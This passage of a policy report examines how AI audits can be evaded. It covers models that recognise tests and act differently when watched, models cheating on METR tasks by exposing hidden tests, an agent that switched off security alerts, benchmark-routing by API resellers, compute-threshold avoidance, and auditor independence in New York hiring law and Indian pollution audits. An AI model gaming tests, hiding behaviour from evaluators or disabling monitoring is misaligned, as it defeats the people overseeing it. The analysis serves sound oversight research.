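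The study concentrated on quantised copies, which store a model's numbers less precisely and so cost less to run. Text classifiers that had told different models apart with about 98 percent accuracy in earlier work did no better than guessing on quantised copies. Benchmarks helped little because Llama 3 70B scored 78.2 percent on MMLU and its quantised copy scored 77.8 percent. A statistical comparison of many answers worked better on a larger model. But when only one answer in five came from the quantised copy, the test flagged the provider about as often as it would have flagged an honest one.

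A copy that scores almost the same may do customers little harm, though Cai and colleagues warn that quantisation can unintentionally change a model's safety behaviour. They also describe an evasion much like Volkswagen's, in which the provider keeps a list of known benchmark questions, sends those to the genuine model and sends everything else to the cheap one. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) raises the same danger for any audit that relies on specially constructed questions. Both papers treat this as a possible attack, and neither reports catching a provider doing it.

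Some resellers appear to substitute a different model for the one they advertise. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", services that resell access to well-known models without documenting where they send the requests. They found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers. They audited three popular ones across 24 combinations of service and model, and 11 combinations failed a check that identifies a model from its characteristic answers. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8 percent through Google's own API and about 37 percent through the resellers. Measured harmfulness was lower than through the official API in some cases and up to nearly twice as high in others, so a researcher could have judged the real model either safer or more harmful than it is. Zhang and colleagues stress that such a check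 is probabilistic and doesn't establish the operator's intent.

Newer methods are more accurate. *KBF* (2026) compares answers to questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, where even its consistent mistakes help to identify it. It caught all 155 substitutions in a test across 16 services and raised no false alarms in 16 honest comparisons. Sixteen comparisons are too few to show that false alarms are rare, because a method that wrongly flagged 17 percent of honest providers would still have about a 5 percent chance of flagging none of the 16.

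*KBF*'s larger limitation is that it needs an official API to compare with. It can expose a reseller whose model differs from the official one, but if the developer changes its own model, the reference changes too. To detect that change, an auditor would have to save answers from the audited version and compare later answers with them. The study of shadow APIs also used the official services as its standard, so it does not show whether a leading developer serves its customers the model that auditors tested.

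### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test, mentioning it and acting on it. The published figures can seem to conflict because they do not all measure the same one of these.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well models recognize tests when asked. They showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked up to five questions about each, such as whether the exchange served a real need. Each transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The probability that a random test transcript scored higher than a random real one ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6,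 where guessing would give 0.5. Among the closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest model recognized tests better than its other models did.

The models also mistook real work for tests. When six of them judged real coding sessions, they called sessions with Gemini models tests about 60 percent of the time, and sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 about 41 percent of the time. A model may therefore call a benchmark a test without being able to tell it from real work. Li and colleagues regard their figures as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, if the models answer honestly. Their real conversations came from public sources and may not match any company's traffic.

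A newer model can recognize more tests than its predecessor while spontaneously mentioning them less often. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) quotes an example from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). When the institute asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5 percent of the tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 percent, but spontaneous remarks about being tested fell from 11.0 to 2.3 percent. A reviewer who counted only the remarks would have concluded that awareness was falling.

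Anthropic has begun to examine its models' internal states instead. An investigator with tools for reading those states reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of the test appears connected to a concrete choice the model made. Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, reached that score in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 32 percent for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company's report barely indicates how, or how much, the awareness changed the model's behaviour. The objection is fair, because awareness doesn't distort a test result if the model would behave the same without it.

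Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that evaluation awareness in Chinese models rose from almost none to near the American level in a few months.

### How training can raise the score alone

Let q be the share of test scenarios that a model takes for tests. Let a be how often it acts safely when it thinks it is in a test, and b how often it does so otherwise. Its safety score is then

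S = q · a + (1 − q) · b.

Suppose a model acts safely in 95 percent of the scenarios it recognises as tests and in 70 percent of the others. If it recognises 40 percent of the scenarios in an audit, it scores 0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 70 = 80 percent. The developer then trains it on thousands of scenarios that resemble the test, and it learns to recognise 80 percent of them. Its score rises to 90 percent, but in real use, where it seldom suspects a test, it still acts safely about 70 percent of the time.

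A model can come to behave differently in use without anyone intending it. Training rewards the model for acting safely in the scenarios it sees. The model can earn that reward by learning to be careful with other people's files or by learning to be careful when a situation looks staged. If every training scenario looks a little staged, the developer cannot tell from the reward which of these the model has learned. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers trained models on invented documents about how evaluations are designed. The models then scored as safer, although they never mentioned being tested.

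A model's awareness that it is being tested may grow even without safety training. OpenAI found that as training to improve capabilities went on, its o3 and newer models reasoned more about how a task would be graded or supervised. The increase appeared in safety tests, capability tests and games. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that this awareness has already influenced the results of safety tests.

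Researchers disagree about how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behavior. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reviews evidence on both sides. One study added or removed remarks about being tested from the reasoning of open-weight models and found little change in their answers. Another found that such reasoning increased refusals in the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, and a third found that it made models less likely to act covertly. Anthropic judged in May 2026 that awareness had only modest effects on Claude Opus 4.8.

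A small outside experiment suggests the answer depends on the model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two of Anthropic's models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34 to 7 percent of attempts, but Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment comes close to measuring the difference between a and b directly, but it used a single environment, and peralice calls the result very tentative. A model that is told about a test may also behave differently from one that only suspects it.

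Models can also behave worse in a test than in use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) draws on a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of whether models respect warnings. They compared how six models behaved in a test and in similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned being tested in 57.0 to 83.7 percent of test cases and 4.6 to 23.5 percent of real ones.

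Success depended most on what a model thought the test was for. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded in 61.3 percent of attempts. When it thought it had to resist malicious instructions hidden in its material, success fell to 22.8 percent, presumably because it mistook the warning for one of those instructions. The study matched test cases with real ones only approximately and covered only six models. Still, a regulator who assumed that awareness of being tested always inflates a model's results would have adjusted these downward when they were already too low.

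### Models that exploit the scoring rule

A model can also spoil a measurement by passing tasks without doing them, whether or not it behaves differently in use. In June 2026, the non-profit evaluator METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks (METR, 2026). METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that the model completes half the time.

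GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model that METR had tested with its standard set-up. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions included code that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR's result for the model depends almost entirely on how METR counts these cheating attempts.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95 percent interval | What the treatment assumes |
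|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model could not have done the task honestly |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The remaining tasks are representative |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given | Getting a pass is the ability that matters |

None of these assumptions is reliable. A model that takes a shortcut might have managed the task without it, so 11.3 hours may be too low. Leaving out the attempts that used exploits removed all the data for several long tasks, which are the most informative for a strong model. Counting exploits as successes measures a real skill, but not the one the tasks were written to measure. METR considers none of the three numbers robust. It still judged that the model fell short of OpenAI's critical threshold for AI that improves itself, but it based this judgment on the long-term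 trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had to approve the report before publication.

Even under the strictest rule, METR can fail only the attempts in which it detects cheating. peralice at first took some of Fable 5.2's flagged attempts for grading errors, because the model's description of its solution did not match its code. METR adds that cheating rates can depend on how the instructions are worded, so a low rate may not reflect the model's general honesty. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because they could have learned to avoid detection.

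### Proving which version is running

The cheapest way to match the audited version to the deployed one is a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the model file that changes if anyone alters a single number in the model. An auditor can record it today at almost no cost. But a matching hash shows only that the developer still has the audited file, not that customers are using that version. The auditor must also record the instructions, filters and tools around the model, which a developer can change without altering the file. The auditor should also note which copy of the model received each test. METR, for example, tested the final GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" copy, presumably one with its safeguards removed.

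Trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a computer chip, can show that the model answering customers is the one that was audited. The chip signs a statement of which code and model it is running, and a customer can check this against the audited hash. Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown with a small Llama model on one Nvidia chip. The system produced about 3 percent less text per second with 64 simultaneous requests, and about 15 percent less with a single request. The first piece of text took 9 to 16 percent longer to arrive. The chips are on sale, but the developer has to use them and open enough of its software for others to check the statement, and everyone has to trust the chip's maker. The largest models run on many chips at once, so the slowdown could be different for them.

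A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust the hardware. It shows mathematically that an answer came from a particular model, without revealing the model. Cai and colleagues describe the extra computation as substantial for large models, so this is the least ready of these methods.

Volkswagen's cars ran the same software in the laboratory and on the road, so checking that the tested and deployed versions matched would not have exposed the cheating. An AI model that recognises tests would also pass this check, because the same model can behave differently when tested and in use.

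### Realistic tests and records of use

More realistic tests can lower q, the share of scenarios that a model takes for tests. OpenAI replays anonymised real conversations with a new model and simulates the replies of the tools it uses. According to Infobae, the company warns that models notice inconsistencies in those replies, and that an environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may seem artificial to the next. Li and colleagues replaced up to the last nine messages of a real conversation with new ones written by the tested model, but the original model's style still affected the scores about as much as before. Evaluators can use such tests now, but they have to keep rebuilding them. The best raw material is customers' conversations, which the developer has and an outside auditor usually does not.

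Records from actual use are the closest equivalent to the road test of Volkswagen's cars. After incidents with a model that could work for long periods, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built new tests from the failures it had seen. It reports that better results on those tests led to safer behaviour in production. This is the company's own account, but it describes behaviour in use, which is the outcome that matters, rather than another test score.

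Incidents also reveal failures that a test writer would be unlikely to think of. Infobae describes an agent that switched off security alerts because it thought a user's request not to send Slack messages covered monitoring notices. But something has to go wrong first, and someone has to notice. If only the developer keeps the records, the developer can also choose what counts as an incident.

### Access and time

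Deeper access would let auditors check such records and look inside the model. An outsider with only an API cannot reproduce Anthropic's 43 percent figure. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see model internals, training processes and governance records, and to interview staff. But they think the two highest of their four AI Assurance Levels are not yet feasible. The British institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* concludes that current methods may not reliably detect a model that deliberately underperforms.

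Evaluators are short of time as well as access. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed on five working days with OpenAI's Astra before its release but got four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. A standard that several evaluators have adopted says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Longer arrangements have only just begun. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published in November 2026, describes a plan for Transluce staff to spend six weeks at OpenAI, examining how well the company's internal tests capture deception and similar behaviour. The main drawbacks for the developer are the staff time required and the risk that secrets leak.

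### Findings that lapse

An accurate audit can be out of date within weeks. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that each finding list its assumptions and lapse automatically when one fails. A new release or a serious incident would trigger a fresh review, and automated checks would look for smaller changes between reviews. Those checks have to continue because a service that passes in one period may change in the next, as Zhang and colleagues point out about resellers.

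A regulator could already write a clause into a certificate that makes it lapse when the system changes, but it is hard to decide which changes should count. If every change voids the certificate, a developer must pay for a new review whenever it repairs a fault, which gives it a reason to put off repairs. If only large changes count, the developer can make the system very different from the audited one through a series of small updates. Suppose a certificate lapses when an update lowers a safety score by more than 2 points from the previous version. Ten updates that each lower the score by 1 point would leave it 10 points down with the certificate still in force. If the rule instead compared each update with the audited version, the certificate would lapse at the third update.

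## What happens when the duty to be reviewed depends on a threshold or a definition?

Laws that require AI reviews apply only to certain systems and companies. A company near the boundary may be able to avoid review altogether, rather than game it, by changing its product, its paperwork or its reading of the law. Some laws set the boundary with a definition, and others with a numerical threshold, such as the amount of computation used to train a model. The best evidence on definitions comes from a New York City law on hiring software. There is far less evidence on thresholds.

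### Which hiring tools count

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to employers and employment agencies that use software to screen job applicants or staff seeking promotion. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to the law, New York was the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial systems. The rules took effect in July 2023. Mondaq's *New York City Releases New Guidance* explains that they cover jobs located in the city at least part of the time and remote jobs attached to an office there. An employer with a covered tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, post a summary of the results online and tell applicants that it uses the tool.

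The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines this narrowly. The employer must rely on the tool's score or ranking alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors.

Suppose an employer gives the software's score 40 percent of the weight, an interview 30 percent and a written test 30 percent. The software has the most weight, so the law applies. If the employer instead describes the interview and the test as a single criterion, "staff assessment", with 60 percent of the weight, the tool arguably falls outside the law, although no applicant's total has changed. This would not work for an employer that uses the software alone to decide whom to interview. The department's example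 of a covered tool is one used only to screen résumés early in the process.

Two employers could therefore use identical software and have different legal duties. Applicants can't see the weights, and *Null Compliance* notes that the law gives them no formal way to challenge an employer's view that it is exempt.

### The impact ratio

The auditor compares how often the tool selects people from different groups:

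impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the group selected most often.

In the department's worked example, a tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants (51.7 percent) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (43.6 percent). The impact ratio for Black applicants is 43.6 / 51.7, or about 0.84. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio and requires no action after a bad result, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

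The ratio is unstable for small groups. The same example includes 17 Native American women, of whom the tool selects 7. Their ratio is 0.79 compared with white men, the group selected most often. If the tool had selected one more of these women, their ratio would have been 0.90. An auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, and these women make up 0.7 percent, so the auditor could lawfully omit the only ratio below 0.8 in the example. The auditor would still have to justify the exclusion and publish the group's selection rate, which would let readers calculate the ratio themselves.

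Employers that use the same tool may share an audit, provided each contributes its own data. Suppose the tool selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women at one employer, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.60. At the other employers, it selects 450 of 900 men and 430 of 900 women. The pooled figures are 500 of 1,000 men and 460 of 1,000 women, so the published ratio is 0.92.

When a tool scores people rather than selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above it, the ratio is a perfect 1.00. But the 20 highest scores could all belong to men, and then an employer that interviews only the top 20 would interview no women.

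### Eighteen reports from 391 employers

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students at Cornell University looked for audit reports and notices from 391 employers in October and November 2023. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its pages on two job sites. Most employers came from a list of those that had hired Cornell graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs. The students did not apply for any jobs, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

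The study found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 (about 5 percent) had posted a report. A missing report has at least seven possible explanations, some of which are lawful. The employer may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. It may not know about the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have an audit that it decided not to publish. It may have sent its notices by email, or posted its documents where the students could not find them. An outsider usually can't tell which explanation applies, a situation the study calls "null compliance".

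The number of employers the law covers is unknown. If 20 of the 267 used covered tools, the 14 reports would mean that 70 percent of covered employers had published an audit. If 200 did, the figure would be 7 percent.

Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, also emailed the employers for the researchers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. They may well have been right, and employers that considered themselves exempt may also have been more willing to reply. Two of the remaining three supplied audits that the search had missed. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but chose not to use them for jobs in New York City, which is a lawful way to avoid the audit.

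Only 9 of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. In a companion study that *Null Compliance* cites, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed auditors, who said that many, if not most, of the tools on the market fail this rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Before the students began searching, one employer had removed a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though nobody outside the company knows why.

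An employer with a bad result has a reason to withhold it. The city's maximum fine of $1,500 a day for a violation comes to $547,500 a year, but a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more, and a published ratio of 0.6 would help the plaintiff. As with the unreleased models on Chatbot Arena, readers see only the results that a company chose to publish. The published ratios are therefore poor evidence about hiring tools in general, although this doesn't prove that employers hid bad audits.

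More reports appeared later, and by early November 2024 Gerchick and colleagues (2025) had collected 44, covering 116 audits. That increase does not show that compliance improved, because the number of covered employers was still unknown.

### What the city checked

The New York State Comptroller examined New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department relied mainly on complaints. The Comptroller's staff tested this by calling the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools, and 75 percent of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

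The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the public posting. One company can account for several violations, so the count does not show how many of the 32 companies broke the law.

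All 32 companies had already published an audit, so the comparison gives no information about employers that judged themselves exempt. The Comptroller's staff looked for possible cases among federal discrimination cases and complaints, a source the department did not routinely use. *Null Compliance* describes the law as giving the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller found that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the department rarely attempted it. If the Comptroller is right, part of the uncertainty about exempt employers came from the department's decision not to investigate.

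The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. This is weak reassurance because the department mostly waited for complaints, and applicants seldom know enough to complain. It fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations but declined to create a process for finding violations beyond complaints. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) describes a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists who will help the department build cases.

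### Lines drawn in computation and revenue

A numerical threshold seems harder to dispute than a phrase like "substantially assist". The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 (Toh and Jain, 2026, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*). California's 2025 frontier AI law also uses 10^26.

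California and Illinois also use revenue. Illinois requires frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. In California, the heaviest duties fall only on developers that have trained a model above the threshold and have more than $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates. Revenue is fairly easy to verify, and using it spares small firms the expense. But a well-funded laboratory can train a very capable model before it has anything to sell, and so avoid the heaviest duties.

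A common approximation for the computation that goes into training is

C ≈ 6 · N · D,

where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model, and D is the number of tokens, the fragments of text it trains on. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just above the EU's line. The table shows how a developer might offer something comparable while staying below it. The models are hypothetical, and each trains on 10 trillion tokens.

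| Design | Training computation per model | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| One large model, 200 billion parameters | 1.2 × 10^25 | Nothing |
| Three specialist models, 100 billion parameters each, with software that sends each request to the right one | 6 × 10^24 | The combined total of 1.8 × 10^25 |
| A small model, 20 billion parameters, trained on the large model's answers | 1.2 × 10^24 | The training of the large model |
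| A medium model, 100 billion parameters, that reasons at length before answering | 6 × 10^24 | The computation spent on each answer |

Training a small model on a larger one's answers is called distillation. The AI Act's recitals, the explanatory text that precedes its articles, partly cover it by counting the computation used to generate synthetic training data. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so if the 200-billion-parameter model wrote all 10 trillion tokens, that would add 4 × 10^24 operations and bring the small model's total to 5.2 × 10^24, still below the threshold. The small model would cross the threshold only if regulators also counted the large model's training, which the recitals do not mention.

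In the last design, the developer uses computation while the model is answering users. If the model generates 100,000 tokens of reasoning instead of 1,000, each answer takes a hundred times as much computation and may be much better, but the training total stays the same. The EU counts computation used to improve a model before deployment, so it doesn't count the computation used to answer users.

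### Avoidance or efficiency?

A developer could choose any of these designs for commercial reasons unrelated to a legal threshold. Small models cost less to run, and letting a model reason for longer often produces better answers than making it larger. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less computation to train GPT-5 than to train its less capable predecessor, GPT-4.5. According to Epoch, OpenAI got better returns by putting more effort into the later stages of training a smaller model than by expanding the initial stage.

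Improvements in training efficiency make a fixed compute threshold less effective even if nobody tries to avoid it. If the computation needed for a given level of ability halves every year, a level that first took 2 × 10^25 operations to reach will take 2.5 × 10^24 three years later. Toh and Jain call training computation a coarse measure whose relation to capability changes as methods improve. They would use it to set a minimum level of control, never a maximum.

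No public evidence appears to show that a developer deliberately kept a model below a computation threshold to escape a legal duty, although the methods for doing so are plausible. Economists sometimes detect avoidance by looking for an unusual number of firms just below a legal limit. Even widespread avoidance would be hard to detect that way here, because there are few frontier models and their developers rarely publish the computation they used. As with an inflated benchmark score, the best evidence of intent would be internal records of why the developer chose the design.

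### Thresholds that developers write for themselves

Developers also set thresholds in their own safety policies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy defines levels of dangerous capability that call for stronger security and tighter controls on a model's release. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, replaced that pledge with published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

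Anthropic mainly argued that if one company pauses while its rivals continue, the developers with the weakest safeguards may set the pace, and the pause might make nobody safer. It also said that telling whether a model had crossed a threshold had proved harder than expected. Critics thought the company was relaxing a promise as it became expensive to keep. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, headlined its article "The end of voluntary pauses".

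Both readings can be right. A lone pause might achieve little, and a promise is still a poor basis for other people's plans if the company can rewrite it. Anthropic made the change openly, so it was not deceptive. But complying with its own policy now means something different, and outsiders cannot easily judge whether the company has a significant lead. An employer has the same kind of discretion when it decides how much weight to give its hiring software.

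### Making a trigger harder to avoid

Adding triggers helps only if meeting any one of them is enough. California's heaviest duties apply only to developers with both high computation and high revenue, so a developer can avoid them by staying below either threshold. Toh and Jain instead propose assigning a system to the highest tier indicated by any one of its capability, its autonomy, the field it works in, or its purpose and safety record, though their scheme governs who may use a system rather than who must undergo an audit. Under such a rule, the developer of the specialist models in the table would gain little from a low computation figure. The drawback, as with more frequent audits, is more false alarms, because each extra trigger could flag a harmless system.

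Hiring tools can also be defined more broadly. Illinois's draft rules would require employers to tell workers when AI is used to "influence or facilitate" an employment decision, according to the National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). An employer could not avoid this requirement by changing how it groups its criteria, but it would have to give notice about many minor uses.

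The power to designate individual models handles unforeseen designs better than a fixed threshold does. The European Commission can classify a model below the compute threshold as a systemic risk, using evidence such as its abilities and number of users. A developer can also argue that a model above the threshold poses no such risk. Designation is probably the best answer to distillation and long reasoning, because the Commission can consider what the finished model does. But the Commission has to learn about the model and be willing to act, and New York's experience shows that a power achieves little when an agency seldom uses it. Designation also leaves companies less certain of their duties, so the regulator should publish its criteria and explain its decisions.

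Regular revision helps keep thresholds and definitions from becoming outdated, but it doesn't address deliberate avoidance. The Commission can amend the EU's threshold, and California's law requires officials to consider every year whether its definitions need updating. Officials may need to lower a threshold as training becomes more efficient, or raise it as growing budgets push ordinary models above it. Each revision also gives companies a chance to lobby for a threshold just above their own products.

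Applying the threshold to companies instead of single models works well against splitting. If the law added up the training computation of a company and its affiliates, the three specialist models would count as 1.8 × 10^25 operations, and a distilled model would be counted together with its developer's larger model. This approach would work less well against outsiders who modify a published model. Toh and Jain cite an experiment that undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. No plausible threshold for computation or revenue would catch a change that small, so a regulator would need some other trigger, such as evidence that the safeguards no longer work.

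A simpler fix for hiring tools is to make employers explain their exemptions. New York City has no central register of audits, and an employer that considers itself exempt doesn't have to tell anyone. The city could require every employer that uses automated screening to file a short statement giving the tool's name, its weight in the decision, and why the law does or does not apply. Inspectors could then check a random sample, including employers that claim to be exempt. Some employers would still misdescribe their tools, but inspectors would have a specific statement to check.

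## Does it matter who chooses and pays the auditor?

A developer that has to undergo a review can often still choose the reviewer. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, observe that in other industries, from financial accounting to food safety, the audited company normally chooses the auditor, pays the fee and receives the report. Their experiment with pollution audits in India is strong evidence that this arrangement distorts audits and that changing it can reduce harm. The evidence about AI auditors is much thinner and consists mostly of testimony and a comparison with credit ratings.

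### Shopping for a lenient auditor

Most review criteria leave something to the auditor's judgement. If a rule requires "adequate safeguards" against misuse, one auditor may accept a model that refuses 95 percent of dangerous requests, while another may insist on 99 percent. Both readings can be honest. A developer whose model refuses 96 percent can pass by hiring the first auditor.

A developer may need to approach only a few auditors to find one that would pass its system. If each auditor independently has a 30 percent chance of passing a borderline system, and the developer can sound out n auditors before hiring one, the chance that at least one would pass it is 1 − 0.7ⁿ. That is 30 percent with one auditor and 83 percent with five. Submitting many variants of a model to a leaderboard gives a developer the same kind of advantage, but here the developer varies the judge instead of the model.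 This can happen without anyone lying, and the public sees one favourable report from a qualified firm.

Payment gives auditors a reason to be the one that the developer finds. Let V be the value of a client's future business and g the amount by which leniency raises the chance of keeping that client. Let d be the chance that someone catches a false report, and L what the auditor then loses. Leniency pays if

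g · V > d · L.

If an auditor's future business with a company is worth $2 million, leniency adds 40 percentage points to the chance of keeping it, and getting caught costs the auditor $5 million, then leniency pays unless the chance of getting caught is above 16 percent. A reform can make leniency less profitable in three ways. It can take the choice of auditor away from the company, so that leniency does less to help the auditor keep the business. It can also have someone check the auditor's work, which raises the chance of getting caught, or it can increase the penalties.

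V includes more than fees, because an evaluator also needs access to the model, which the developer can refuse next time. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California State Assembly, says evaluators have told her that "we have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. A non-profit evaluator that charged nothing could feel the same pressure. Neither account shows that an evaluator softened a finding.

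### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, in western India, introduced yearly audits for industrial plants with high pollution potential. Each plant hired an auditor, who was supposed to visit in three seasons, measure air and water pollution, and report to the plant and the state's pollution control board. The board recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off auditors who filed false reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

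Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo and her co-authors (Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan) worked with the board to test a different system. Their sample was 473 small and medium-sized plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, and they put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules for two years:

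- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover an average audit and leave a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings without warning, using the same methods at the same places. Half of these repeat checks took place within ten days of the audit.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat checks.

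To set the pay, the researchers subtracted the repeat reading from the auditor's reading for each pollutant and divided by the standard deviation of the repeat readings. They combined the results into one index for water and one for air, and averaged the two:

Δ = (Δ_water + Δ_air) / 2.

An auditor whose readings matched the repeat checks exactly had a Δ of 0. Because the differences keep their signs, honest random errors tend to cancel out, but consistently reporting low readings does not. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000.

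Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of the plants still audited under the old rules. The auditors of those plants did not know this might happen, so the researchers could compare ordinary audit reports with independent readings.

### Readings just below the limit

The legal limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit and that 73 percent had readings between 75 and 100 percent of it. In the repeat checks, 59 percent of plants were over the limit and only 19 percent were in that range.

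Duflo and colleagues conclude that the auditors were making up figures, because the auditors' readings clustered just below the limit and the repeat readings did not. Honest readings could also cluster there if plants spent just enough on pollution control to comply, or if the regulator had set the limit where most plants already were, but then the repeat readings would have clustered too. A plant that barely complies presumably attracts less attention than one that complies by a wide margin, and inventing a figure costs less than taking a measurement.

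| Result | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings at 75–100% of the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings at 75–100% of the limit, according to repeat checks | 19% | 14% |
| Extra share of readings, for all pollutants, that auditors reported as compliant compared with repeat checks | 29 points | 5 points |

The new rules therefore removed about 80 percent of the false reports of compliance. Fifteen audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the second year. When the researchers compared each firm's reports under the two sets, they found that the same firm told the truth more often when its income didn't depend on pleasing the plant. This ruled out the explanation that more honest firms had joined the new system.

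An independent survey about six months after the last audits found that plants under the new rules also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants cut their pollution the most, probably because the board kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. Yet auditors under the new rules reported readings 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations higher than those under the old rules. A regulator who had only the audit reports would have wrongly concluded that the reform increased pollution.

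### What the experiment leaves open

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat checks together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. They added the accuracy bonus a year later, and some evidence suggests it had its own effect, but they did not randomise it separately. They think the parts depend on each other. Auditors who were paid more but not checked could still take bribes. Checks would do little without random assignment, because a reputation for leniency would still bring in clients. Even independently assigned auditors will not take measurements if they cannot cover the cost.

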